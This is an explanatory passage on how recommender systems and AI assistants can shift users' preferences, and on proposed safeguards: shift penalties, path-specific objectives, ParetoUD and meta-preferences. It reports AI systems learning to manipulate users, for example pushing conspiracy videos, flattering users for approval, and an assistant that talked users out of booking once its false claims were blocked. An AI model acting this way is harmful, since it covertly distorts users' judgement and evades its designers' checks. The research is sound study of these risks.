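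### Measuring departure from a safe shift

The penalty uses this measure of distance:

$$D(u^{\pi}, u^{\text{safe}}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\, x_t^{\pi} \cdot u_t^{\pi} \;-\; x_t^{\pi} \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}} \,\big]$$

Here $x_t^{\pi}$ is the item the user picks at step $t$ from those policy $\pi$ offers. The user's preferences at that step are $u_t^{\pi}$, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is what they would have been after a safe shift. Multiplying an item by a set of preferences gives the item's value to someone with those preferences. If an item is worth 0.9 to the shifted user but would have been worth only 0.5 had their preferences changed naturally, it adds 0.4.

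Unlike the courtesy penalty, this sum can go down as well as up. An item worth 0.5 to the shifted user and 0.9 to the natural one subtracts 0.4, so the two items give a distance of zero even though the user's preferences have changed. The formula measures how much more the shifted user values the recommendations than the natural user would. That is arguably a better target than the size of the change, because it is the part of the score a system could gain by changing people.

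Suppose the penalty has weight $\nu$ and the safe alternative is doing nothing. Showing a conspiracy video to influenced Bob earns 100, but natural Bob would have scored it at −100, so the penalty is $200\nu$. The system therefore earns $100 - 200\nu$ per step, compared with 10 for leaving natural Bob alone. Over a long enough horizon, converting him is worthwhile only if $\nu$ is below 0.45. As with the merging car, the penalty discourages the behavior but doesn't rule it out, so designers have to set the weight high enough.

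### What the simulation found

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because they could compare estimated preferences with true ones only in simulation. Each user's taste and each item was a direction on a circle, and users valued items more the closer they were to their taste. Users' tastes started at around 130 degrees and gradually shifted to suit what they expected to see. The researchers made users with tastes near 80 degrees choose more consistently, and those near 270 much more consistently, so a recommender got more engagement from users in these two regions.

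With random recommendations, users' preferences drifted mostly towards 80 degrees. A recommender trained for long-run engagement pushed them towards 270 degrees instead, and a myopic one pushed them the same way less strongly. The researchers scored the recommendations by users' preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have had with random recommendations.

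| Preferences used for scoring | Myopic | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

On the sum, the long-horizon recommender scored 35% worse than the myopic one, which scored 40% worse than the penalised one. The penalised recommender's lead was partly predictable, because the researchers trained it to raise this sum and trained the other two only on the preferences users had at the time. The result shows that training can satisfy the penalty, but not that the sum measures what is good for users.

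The penalty also reduced engagement more than Carroll and colleagues suggest. They describe the loss as slight, but the score at the time fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. The new score was only about 8% below the myopic recommender's. A company that trains for long-run engagement would therefore have to give up much more engagement than one that doesn't.

In these runs, the software was given an exact model of how the simulated users change. A real platform would have to learn this from its records, so the researchers repeated the test with a network trained only on past slates and picks. The penalised recommender still did much better, with a true sum of 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalised one. But the network estimated the unpenalised recommender's sum at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. Most of the error came from natural preferences, which could never be observed. The network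 estimated their score at 1.48 when it was actually −1.83, so a designer would have concluded that users' natural selves mildly liked recommendations they would in fact have disliked.

### The same clicks from different preferences

All these estimates depend on an assumed choice model, a rule that connects what people want with what they pick. Carroll and colleagues assume that the probability of picking item $x$ from a slate $s$ is

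$$P(x \mid s, u) \;\propto\; P(x \text{ in } s)\; e^{\beta\, x \cdot u}$$

The first factor is the item's share of the slate, and $\beta$ describes how consistently the user picks what they value. Suppose someone picks cooking videos three times as often as news when the feed offers equal amounts of both. Cooking must be worth about 1.1 more to them than news if $\beta$ is 1, but only about 0.27 more if $\beta$ is 4. The same picks could come from an erratic person with a strong preference or a consistent person with a weak one. If a feed makes people more consistent, designers who hold $\beta$ fixed will mistake this for a change in what people want.

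When the researchers gave the network a somewhat inaccurate choice model, its estimates of preferences stayed close to the best possible ones. Larger errors in the model made the estimates worse. The researchers suggest that designers could detect a bad choice model because it predicts choices poorly, but this check can't distinguish between two explanations that predict the same choices. They acknowledge that the true preferences may be impossible to identify.

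No published study appears to have tested this penalty on real users as of October 2026. Netflix has run the kind of experiment that could check one part of the method. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week test with eight groups of about a million users each. Netflix promoted a different category to each group, such as films or unscripted shows, to validate a model of how recommendations affect what people choose. The test concerned choices, so it could not show whether anyone's preferences had changed.

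A platform could estimate natural shifts more directly by giving a random group of users a random feed for months and surveying them. It would have to keep that group's data away from the main recommender. Otherwise the recommender could learn from the experiment, as one did from the bedtime reminders in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, and change the comparison group's feeds.

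### Giving no credit for a changed person

Designers can also leave out the penalty and stop rewarding the system for what it gains through changes in a person's state. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt propose this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, and give political beliefs as an example. With this approach, nobody has to decide which beliefs are desirable, because the system has no incentive to promote any.

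For each action $a$, the system calculates

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\, Z_{\bar a},\, a}$$

This is the total reward from taking action $a$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards, computed as if the delicate state $Z$ developed under a default action $\bar a$. In the causal diagram, the calculation removes every arrow through which the system could affect $Z$. Unlike myopic training, it lets the system plan ahead for everything else.

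In the paper's example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person standing next to a river is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific agent calculates the reward for the short way as if the person were still there, gets 0, and takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the path-specific agent takes the short way.

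This objective would undo much of the Berkeley group's work if we applied it to the merging car. If we make the driver's speed delicate, with holding speed as the default, the car waits, like the overcautious cars that treat people as moving obstacles. Waiting is a poor way to drive, because traffic flows only if people adjust to each other. The objective is much more attractive for a news feed, since few people want a feed to gain by changing what they believe or want.

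With natural Bob as the default, every conspiracy video scores −100, so converting him is never worthwhile at any horizon. The simplest default, which freezes the person's state as it is at the moment of each decision, gives less protection. A video recommended at random might convert Bob, and from then on the system would score its options by influenced Bob's preferences and deliberately show him more conspiracy videos. In the ice-cream example, an agent that acts at random 10% of the time sometimes pushes the person by accident and then takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues think this adaptability is often desirable, but it also lets a feed gain reward from changes it caused by accident.

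### Influence without an incentive

A feed with no incentive to influence its users can still influence them. Suppose that 60% of readers with a certain outlook click on one article and 50% click on another, and that the first also happens to radicalise its readers. The path-specific feed shows the first article because more people click on it now, and their radicalisation neither raises nor lowers the feed's reward. A penalty like that of Carroll and colleagues could count against the article if later recommendations suited the radicalised reader better than the natural one.

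*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) says that an agent causes an outcome intentionally only if the outcome helps it achieve its utility. By this definition, the feed doesn't radicalise anyone intentionally. Farquhar and colleagues call a state "stable" if such unintended effects are unlikely to do harm, and their method is safe only for stable states. They think political beliefs are plausibly stable, because people already withstand influences from many directions, but they admit that stability is hard to prove.

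They also tried the method in the toy news service of Krueger and colleagues, where visitors become more interested in whatever they see. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in preferences but did not stop it. It caused no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. Even a random recommender caused some drift, and accurate recommenders caused more because they repeatedly showed people the same topics.

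The objective is also hard to calculate for real people. A designer would need to know how someone would respond over several steps if they had seen the conspiracy videos but their preferences had developed as if they hadn't. No experiment can put a person in that position. Farquhar and colleagues point out that even ideal experiments cannot identify the quantity without further assumptions, except for effects within a single step. A simulation can supply it, but the answer then depends entirely on the simulated users, as it did for Carroll and colleagues.

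### Braking costs and preference baselines

*Non-local Evasive Overtaking of Downstream Incidents in Distributed Behavior Planning* (2022) describes MOBIL, a lane-change rule that traffic engineers have long used. The rule compares each nearby car's acceleration with and without the lane change. The car changes lanes if its own gain in acceleration, plus a politeness factor $p$ times the combined gain of the cars behind, exceeds a threshold. If the car gains 1 metre per second squared and the car behind loses 2, the total is 0.6 when $p$ is 0.2 and 0 when $p$ is 0.5. According to *Driving Intention Recognition and Lane Change Prediction on the Highway* (2019), analyses of real traffic put $p$ at about 0.2.

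Nobody observes how the driver would have accelerated without the lane change, either. But that prediction has to hold for only a few seconds, the driver was probably keeping a steady speed just before, and sensors can measure how hard they actually brake. For a feed, the prediction covers months in which the user also talks to friends, changes jobs and reads other things. At the end, nobody has a measurement of the user's actual preferences or of the ones they would have had.

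The baselines for cars have rough counterparts for feeds. An absent robot corresponds to having no recommender, which Carroll and colleagues approximate with random recommendations. But a random feed draws on whatever people have posted, so it will contain a lot of outrage if years of engagement-based ranking have led them to post it. A fully helpful robot resembles Carroll and colleagues' ideal of a user who can examine everything, but no data exist for such a user. A robot that carries on as before corresponds to the platform's current feed. This baseline is the easiest to measure because companies already test new versions against old ones, but a new feed that influences people as much as the old one would receive no penalty.

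Even a perfectly measured baseline could be a bad one. Few people would object to comparing a driver's journey with an undisturbed one, but a person left alone may drift into gambling or lose interest in their friends, and a penalty for departing from that path would discourage a system from helping. Diana's fitness assistant has the same payoffs as Bob's recommender, so any $\nu$ above 0.45 that protects him also stops the assistant from nudging her. For the sake of caution, Carroll and colleagues accept that their penalty will sometimes fall on harmless changes. They also warn against optimising only for closeness to initial preferences, because the system would then try to keep people's preferences fixed. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that any solution has to take into account which preferences people want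 to have. On that view, a system could treat Bob and Diana differently if Bob wanted to stay as he was and Diana wanted to become someone who exercises.

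## Which of a person's changing preferences should a system serve?

The penalty on preference shifts protects Bob only because its designers decided beforehand that natural Bob should be the judge. If a system can change the standard by which people judge it, someone has to choose which standard counts, and they can't do that by adjusting the weight of the penalty.

Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper introducing the DR-MDP illustrates the problem with a user named Alice. To protect her health, she tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant must override either this request or the earlier instruction, which she gave because she expected such a request. Training the assistant to maximise her later satisfaction would not resolve the conflict, because it might learn that soothing her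 worries about her health pleases her more than encouraging her to eat well. She would then be truly content with a diet that would once have horrified her.

### Eight ways to score a changing person

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Four of them add up a score for every step and differ only in the state of mind, $\theta$, that does the scoring:

$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), \qquad \theta = \theta_t,\ \theta_H,\ \theta_0 \ \text{or}\ \theta^*$$

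Real-time reward evaluates each step using $\theta_t$, the person as they are at that step. The argument for it is that whoever lives through a moment should judge it, but over three or more steps this reward favours converting Bob.

Final reward scores every step using $\theta_H$, the person's preferences after the last step. People often understand their own interests better in hindsight, but that doesn't protect them when the system has shaped the preferences they judge by. Final reward also ignores any objection they had at the start.

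Initial reward uses $\theta_0$, the person as they were at the start, so no later change in the person can alter a score. The system can still have a reason to change the person, and the objective can also trap people in the preferences they happened to start with.

Privileged reward uses $\theta^*$, a single state of mind that the designers consider the right judge. One candidate is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. The objective works well if the designers choose the right state, but nobody can put a person into such an ideal state and ask them what they want. Carroll and colleagues also cite earlier proofs that behaviour alone isn't enough to tell which of someone's choices reflect preferences and which reflect biases.

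Natural-shift reward scores each step by the preferences the person would probably have had by then if the system had done nothing. People can then develop as they would have anyway. But the system gets no credit for helping someone become better than they would have alone.

Constrained real-time reward uses the same score as real-time reward, but it allows only policies under which the person's state of mind would change in the same ways, with the same probabilities, as if the system did nothing. This rules out influence by definition, but it may also rule out nearly everything useful. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy it allows is doing nothing.

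A myopic reward includes only the real-time score for the current step. This removes the incentive to change a person's preferences to raise later scores, but not the incentive to use clickbait.

The remaining objective, ParetoUD, gives every possible version of the person a veto. The table below applies all eight objectives to Bob over three steps, starting from his natural state.

| Objective | Always show conspiracy content | Always do nothing | Best policy |
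|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | 100 | 30 | Show it |
| Final | 300 | 30 | Show it |
| Initial | −300 | 30 | Do nothing |
| Natural-shift | −300 | 30 | Do nothing |
| Constrained real-time | Not allowed | 30 | Do nothing |
| Myopic (first step only) | −100 | 10 | Do nothing |
| Privileged, natural Bob judges | −300 | 30 | Do nothing |
| Privileged, influenced Bob judges | 300 | −300 | Show it |
| ParetoUD | Vetoed by natural Bob | Allowed | Do nothing |

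The totals follow from Bob's payoffs, and the last column matches the best policies that Carroll and colleagues list. Under most objectives, the best policy is to leave Bob alone, but often only because he starts out natural. If he starts out influenced, the best policy under both initial and myopic reward is to show him conspiracy content at every step. Under natural-shift reward, the best policy is to show it once and then stop, because without the system he would have recovered by the second step. Under every objective where the system should leave natural Bob alone, it should also leave tired Diana on her sofa.

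### The reluctant poet

Optimizing initial reward can make a system act against what a person now wants, even though it seems respectful because the system does what the person asked for. Suppose the system learns Bob's reward function while he is influenced, and he later recovers by chance. He no longer wants conspiracy videos, but the system still follows the reward function it learned and influences him again.

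Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, adapting a term from debates about whether advanced AI could fix the values of a whole society. Relearning Bob's preferences every month wouldn't necessarily help, because influenced Bob would ask for the same thing each time. A therapy chatbot could do similar harm if it learned its objective from a client who currently endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It would encourage those patterns, even if the client would have come to question them on his own.

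Initial reward can also push people away from the preferences it is supposed to serve. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, though his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it.

Suppose ambitious Derek scores each year as a poet at 10 and each year without poetry at 0 (both numbers are invented). Over ten years, the assistant earns 100 points under initial reward for pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, and nothing for leaving him alone. In the paper's version, once Derek is a poet, he scores his life at −10 per step. The assistant has changed his preferences and made him miserable to satisfy an ambition he no longer has.

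Natural-shift reward gives the same bad result. Derek would have stayed ambitious if left alone, so this objective scores every outcome by his ambitious preferences. Real-time reward, which turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, leaves Derek alone. Of the eight objectives, only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid both bad outcomes however the designers set them up, and they do so by having the system do nothing in either case. One could also dispute that leaving Derek alone is right, since some people would choose an unhappy life of writing over a contented one without it. Carroll and colleagues say their own verdicts on such cases are judgement calls.

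In another of their thought experiments, a robot gets in someone's way, much like the merging car. The two play Overcooked, a video game set in a shared kitchen, where each dish takes three deliveries of onions and one of a plate and is worth 25 points. The person also gets a little extra for doing the job they like, and doing a job makes them like it more. Someone who likes only delivering plates can get 1 extra point per dish, while someone who likes only delivering onions can get 3.

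Under real-time reward, the robot gains by blocking the plates until the person gives up and starts carrying onions. Under initial reward, if the person starts out liking only plates, the robot gains by keeping them away from the onions, because a person who comes to like onions would deliver fewer plates. This holds even when delivering an onion would help the team's score. The robot interferes under both objectives, and choosing between them only changes which job it blocks.

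### A veto for every version of the person

ParetoUD has two parts. The "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. With $V_\theta(\pi)$ again as the total score that the person in state $\theta$ gives policy $\pi$, a policy is unambiguously desirable if

$$V_\theta(\pi) \geq V_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

A policy is permitted only if every version of the person that the system could bring about would consider it at least as good as inaction. The "Pareto" condition then rules out any permitted policy that could be made better for one version without becoming worse for another.

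The rule sometimes permits action. In the paper's example, Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they took up, so no single policy is best for every version of Taylor. But the undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the assistant may encourage either career. Constrained real-time reward would have forbidden this influence, even though no version of Taylor objects to it.

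Such agreement is probably rare. Tired Diana's veto stops the fitness assistant, no matter how glad energised Diana would be. Vetoes are even more likely because the definition of a cognitive state includes moods. Suppose a tutor offers a course of ten lessons, and doing nothing scores 0 in every state of mind. The student scores each lesson at 3 when eager, 5 after graduating and −1 just after failing a test, so the course totals are 30, 50 and −10. Because −10 is lower than the score for doing nothing, the student who has just failed a test vetoes the entire course, although that mood may last only one evening.

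Designers could exclude passing moods from the vote, but then they are again choosing which versions of the person count.

Doing nothing may be an acceptable result for a news feed, but it defeats the purpose of a tutor or a therapist, because people go to them to change. Carroll and colleagues recognise that beneficial influence may be the main reason to build such systems. They suggest that if no action passes the test, designers should reconsider whether to build the system. This makes sense for a feed that pushes conspiracy videos, but it would also rule out a tutor whose students sometimes become discouraged.

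*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) criticises the rule for this conservatism, arguing that it would often recommend inaction because inaction always passes the test. Passing the test is not quite enough, though, because the Pareto part discards inaction whenever every version of the person would gain from something else, as with Taylor. The rule recommends inaction when even one version objects to every alternative.

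### How well does a changed life go?

One might hope that a theory of well-being would decide between Derek's two selves. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, which comes from the same 1984 book, Parfit sorts such theories into three kinds:

- On hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest one, so Derek should stay away from poetry.
- On desire-fulfilment theories, it is the life that best fulfils their desires throughout. Derek's ambition and his later misery both count, and someone still has to weigh one against the other.
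- On objective list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they want them. If writing fine poems is one of those things, it counts in favour of the poet's life however Derek feels about it.

A designer who picks one of the eight objectives therefore takes a side in this debate, or at least acts as if they had.

According to a commentary in *Derek Parfit's Reasons and Persons* (2020), edited by Andrea Sauchelli, Parfit also thought that a person's actual desires should not determine how well things would go for them in other circumstances. If he was right, natural Bob's horror is the wrong measure of how well things go for influenced Bob. That gives some support to real-time reward and weakens the case for giving natural Bob a veto.

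But a theory of how well a life goes does not settle what a system may do to bring that life about. Someone could accept that influenced Bob is doing well by his own standards and still object to the way the feed changed him.

### What people want to want

None of the eight objectives directly scores how a person's preferences changed. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, argue that people have preferences about how their preferences change, and that a system should take those preferences into account. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, such as wishing to be free of a prejudice. A preference-change preference is about how one's preferences change. For example, someone may welcome a taste they acquired by learning, but resent the same taste if a technique they were unaware of produced it.

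*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, by Ashton and Franklin, gives everyday examples of people wishing their preferences were different. A guilty pleasure is something a person enjoys but wishes they didn't. One author dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A feed that always served his present taste would keep that taste as it is, though he wants it to change.

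Carroll and colleagues suggest letting a person's reward function score the change from one reward function to another, which could distinguish Diana's case from Bob's. Suppose tired Diana adds $m$ points if a nudge turns her into someone who wants to exercise. One nudge then scores $-100 + m$ and being left alone scores 10, so she favours the nudge if $m$ is above 110. Natural Bob doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist, so his $m$ is negative and he still objects. If Diana's $m$ is only 20, the assistant leaves her alone too. This fits a warning from Franklin and colleagues that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

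The same paper uses meta-preferences to criticise privileged reward. Many theories define a person's true interests as what they would want after calm reflection with full information. Franklin and colleagues reply that requiring calm reflection is itself a meta-preference, which not everyone shares. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives.

Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender should ask for consent before it shows something likely to change a user's preferences, much as film classifications warn viewers. It could also tell users what it has inferred about them, for instance that they like musicals from the 1970s, and let them reject the inference. To ask for consent, the system would have to predict how each recommendation changes people, and these changes are hard to estimate even after they happen. When the system asks also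 matters, because Bob, once influenced, would readily agree to more conspiracy videos.

A more basic objection is that a system could change the meta-preferences too. If a fitness assistant gains from nudges that Diana endorses, it also gains by raising her $m$ from 20 to 120. Ashton and Franklin concede this, but they expect meta-preferences to be harder to shift, because a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy. Larger events can change such wishes. A chronic illness may be what the philosophers L. A. Paul and Richard Pettigrew call a transformative experience. Ashton and Franklin say that nobody knows how easily a recommender could do the same. Asking about preferences over meta-preferences would raise the same problem, because the system could change those too.

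People may also be unable to endorse some valuable changes in advance. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of *Aspiration*, Callard (2018) describes a dilemma for people trying to acquire new values. If the new values follow from the old ones, the person is only working out what they already cared about. If the new values contradict the old ones or are unrelated to them, it is hard to see how the change could be the person's own doing.

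Diana's case is easier because she already wants to be someone who exercises. A student who sees no value in mathematics has no wish to love it, and a tutor who waited for that wish might never teach them to. A rule requiring consent to each change would protect the student from manipulation, but it would also prevent some of the best teaching.

### Limits on how a system may change people

Kanwal and Tran start from the view that influence is unavoidable and often good. In their proposal, the system maximises its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to five constraints:

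- **Inner coherence.** The system must not create too much conflict between a person's momentary wants, goals, identity and values.
- **Reflective endorsement.** Looking back at the end, the person must not strongly reject what happened.
- **Bounded influence.** The person's preferences must stay within a set distance of where they would have been under a baseline policy.
- **Epistemic integrity.** Factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences must not be expected to grow.
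- **Empowerment.** When the system is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open.

They call these meta-preferences, but designers would impose them on everyone instead of learning them from each user.

Reflective endorsement would not protect Bob, because influenced Bob approves of his own conversion, just as he does under final reward. Epistemic integrity would protect him, as long as the conspiracy theories are false and someone can establish that. It wouldn't stop an assistant from nudging Diana to exercise, since she needn't believe anything false to do so. By adding information about beliefs, the constraints can therefore distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, even though the two have identical states, actions and rewards. This is an advantage over all eight objectives. Epistemic integrity would not help Derek, though, if he knew exactly what a poet's life was like.

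For bounded influence, the distance at step $t$ is

$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the baseline policy and $d$ is a measure of distance between preferences. One limit applies to each $\Delta(t)$ and another to their sum. The baseline need not be inaction. For an AI tutor, Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor, which lets students change about as much as good teaching normally changes them.

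The formula misses some changes because it compares averages. If a feed is equally likely to push a centrist to the far left or the far right, the average stays in the centre and the distance is zero. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence compares the full probability distributions, so it would detect the change.

The proposal is a sketch, and Kanwal and Tran report no experiments. They leave open the limits, the baselines and the ways of measuring distance and error, and they say that their choice of constraints rests on value judgements. They also admit that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination.

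Developers face a version of this problem when they collect moral judgements to train a system and people later change their answers. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that the right response depends on why the answers changed. The later answers should count if people have thought the matter through, but there is a case for keeping the earlier ones if people have started ignoring some of the information in front of them. Developers may not be able to tell which happened from the answers alone.

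Designers of a narrow product can often choose by hand which preferences it should serve. Installing a fitness assistant, for example, gives at least some indication that it should serve the preferences Diana has when she is energised. A social feed or general-purpose assistant must serve people like Bob, Diana and Derek, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that a single objective would produce acceptable behaviour towards all of them. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people usually manage to help others through change in ways both sides find acceptable, without an agreed theory of whose preferences should count.

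## Where does the comparison with driving break down?

The largest difference is that a feed or assistant can change what a person wants, while a merging car can't. They also differ in how they influence people, how they come to do it, how soon the effect is visible, whose interests they serve and which laws apply to them. Some of these differences make influence over users more worrying than influence over drivers, and others make it less worrying.

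### Changing a mind with good reasons

An assistant can change what someone does by telling them something true and relevant, whereas the driver who brakes for the merging car has been given no argument for braking. Suppose a user plans to take two medicines together, and the assistant explains that they interact dangerously. The assistant has changed what the user believes and does, but it has done nothing wrong.

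The number of minds an AI system changes is therefore a poor measure of harm. In the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems apparently changed minds by supplying a lot of information. Whether that harmed anyone depends on how accurate and relevant the information was. Even accurate information can mislead. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* gives the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real, recent crashes.

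The same paper identifies four properties that a definition of manipulation might include:

- **Incentives.** Influencing the person would raise the reward that the system receives in training.
- **Intent.** The system behaves as if it had worked out how the influence will serve its objective. This implies nothing about consciousness, and the designers remain responsible.
- **Covertness.** The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
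- **Harm.** The person ends up worse off. On one definition, they would have been better off on balance if the system had not acted.

Four systems compare as follows:

| | Incentive | Intent | Covertness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Merging car** | Yes, because braking opens the gap | Yes, because the planner computes the driver's reply | Low, because the driver sees the car | Usually a few lost seconds |
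| **Clickbait feed** | Yes, because a misleading headline gets the click | Unclear | Partial, because readers notice a bad article but not why the feed chose it | Small each time |
| **Maths tutor** | Yes, if its reward depends on what students learn | Yes, if it plans the lessons | Low, if the student asked for lessons | Usually none |
| **Flattering assistant** | Yes, if its training rewards approval | Unclear | High for many users | Sometimes serious |

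The car and the tutor can both have an incentive to influence people and intend to do so, yet few people would call either manipulative. The tutor, which chooses the order of maths exercises, is useful only because it changes what students believe, and students can consent to that. Some researchers would treat all intentional influence as manipulation, which avoids arguments about harm but means the tutor counts as manipulative.

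The driving experiments demonstrated only incentive and intent, so they cannot show by themselves that a system's influence is wrong. To judge a feed or an assistant, we also need to know what its users understood and how they fared.

Manipulation is covert, which separates it from persuasion and coercion. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* counts influence as persuasion if the person knows about it and accepts it, and as coercion if they know about it but don't accept it. Coercion leaves a person's judgement intact but removes all the acceptable options except one. The merging table is closer to coercion than to manipulation, because the driver can lose 1 point by braking or 10 by crashing, and correctly chooses to brake.

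A flattering assistant leaves the user's options open but can distort the user's judgement of them. In this respect its influence is more worrying than the car's, because the driver at least knows what happened and can object. It is not always clear what counts as manipulation, though. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body may frighten people without telling them anything new, but many would hesitate to call them manipulative.

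### Planned influence and learned influence

The Berkeley planner uses an explicit model of the driver, so engineers can read the predicted reaction in the plan. They can also turn off the planned influence by removing that reaction from the calculation.

Recommenders and language models learn their policies through training, which may never find a way of influencing people that would increase the system's reward. The data or training may be insufficient, or the system may be too simple to carry out the strategy. Training can also settle on a policy that is better than all similar ones but not the best overall.

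Suppose a feed could make users far more engaged by showing them one unwelcome kind of post five times in a row, with no benefit from fewer than five. If the feed shows such posts at random 1% of the time, the chance that a given five posts in a row are all of this kind is one in ten billion. On a platform that showed 100 posts a day to each of 100 million users, this would happen about once a day, which is probably too rare to affect training. But if each unwelcome post brought in a few extra clicks later, as in the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, training could reach the strategy one step at a time.

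An incentive is therefore not evidence of behaviour. Clickbait and angry posts provide some indirect evidence of learned behaviour. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* points out that platforms have had to deliberately demote such posts, which suggests that their recommenders had learned to promote them. But competition among the posts' writers and the way posts spread between users could explain at least part of the problem.

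Manipulative behaviour can also appear without an incentive. Language models learn from novels and internet text, which contain many examples of people manipulating each other, and may imitate them. Changing the objective might not remove behaviour that came from the training text.

Researchers can read the car's program to check whether it intends its influence. Ashton defines a system as intending a result if it had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause the result, and benefited from it. The Berkeley planner meets all four conditions. Finding out what a language model foresaw is much harder.

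Researchers can instead change the system's situation and see how its behaviour adapts. If it finds another way to influence people when the old way stops working, the influence probably serves its objective. Something like this happened when Williams and colleagues vetoed false booking claims and the assistant learned to talk users out of booking.

Learned influence is less worrying than planned influence because it may never develop, but more worrying because nobody can read the policy to find out whether it has.

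### Effects that take months to appear

A driver who is cut off brakes within a second or two, but a belief may take months to change, and by then many other things could have caused the change. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* rates how difficult various obstacles are for four kinds of study. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and a dash means the obstacle doesn't apply.

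| Obstacle | Deployed system, real users | Deployed system, simulated users | Test system, real users | Test system, simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making the study realistic | Low | High | High | High |
| Getting access to the system | High | High | – | – |
| Following effects over a long time | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Measuring changes in beliefs, preferences or moods | High | Low | High | Low |
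| Telling manipulation from persuasion or coercion | High | – | High | – |

Slow effects are easiest to follow in simulations, but simulations are also among the least realistic studies. Most of the driving experiments used test systems with real users, where slow effects are hard to study. They largely avoided this difficulty because an encounter on the road lasts only seconds.

Slow effects are also likely to be small when researchers first look for them, and detecting small effects takes large samples. Suppose people rate a belief from 0 to 100, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 98 people in each group. For a 1-point difference, they need about 9,800. They must also keep those people in the study for as long as the effect takes to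 develop. Measuring each person's belief beforehand would reduce the number of people needed, but researchers would have to start the study before the influence begins.

Asking people whether a system has changed them doesn't work well either. Ashton and Franklin (2022) describe an experiment by Hall, Johansson and Strandberg in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*. The experimenters secretly altered the record of participants' stated preferences, and the participants often changed their views to match. People who can do that may not notice how a feed has changed their opinions over a year. The question can also bias the answer, because some people tend to say yes to whatever an interviewer suggests.

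Ashton and Franklin conclude that it becomes impossible to know whether a system is serving its users very well or has changed them so that it appears to. This is true for most outsiders, but too pessimistic for a company that can assign feeds at random and survey users before and after.

The delay makes influence over users more worrying, because engineers can correct only the mistakes they find out about. If a planner makes drivers brake too hard, engineers can see it in the first day's records. But a feed that slowly makes people more suspicious of their neighbours could run for years while its metrics improve. The same lack of evidence is a reason not to be sure that feeds have already done this.

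### Millions of users and a company

A merge mostly stops mattering once the cars separate, whereas a feed shows content to the same people every day, and the people it changes go on to influence each other. The number of people affected doesn't alone distinguish feeds from driving, since many cars can run the same planner.

A feed or an assistant can also treat each person differently. The original Berkeley planner applied one reward function to every driver, while the assistant that Williams and colleagues trained learned to single out 2% of its users. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* cites Willis on what this means for consumer law. A company that tailors its messages to individuals may produce more versions than it can monitor or later recover. Courts often ask how a reasonable person would respond to an advertisement, but that test is hard to apply when the company aimed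 the message at one person at a particular moment in their day.

The car's objective covers its own journey, and the driver behind has no reason to think that the car is on their side. Someone who asks an assistant which laptop to buy may well assume that it is on theirs, even if the company that runs it earns a commission. Suppose laptop A earns the company 8 and is worth 5 to the user, while laptop B earns the company 2 and is worth 9 to the user. If the objective gives weight $w$ to the commission and $1 - w$ to the user's benefit, the assistant recommends A when

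$$8w + 5(1 - w) > 2w + 9(1 - w)$$

which means when $w$ is above 0.4. The user sees the recommendation but not $w$.

On the other hand, people can choose their assistant and leave it, whereas drivers can't choose the cars around them. A company that wants to keep its customers therefore has some reason to treat them well, but only where doing so is profitable. A platform could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month and adjust the feed to match, but it would probably lose advertising revenue whenever someone asked for less.

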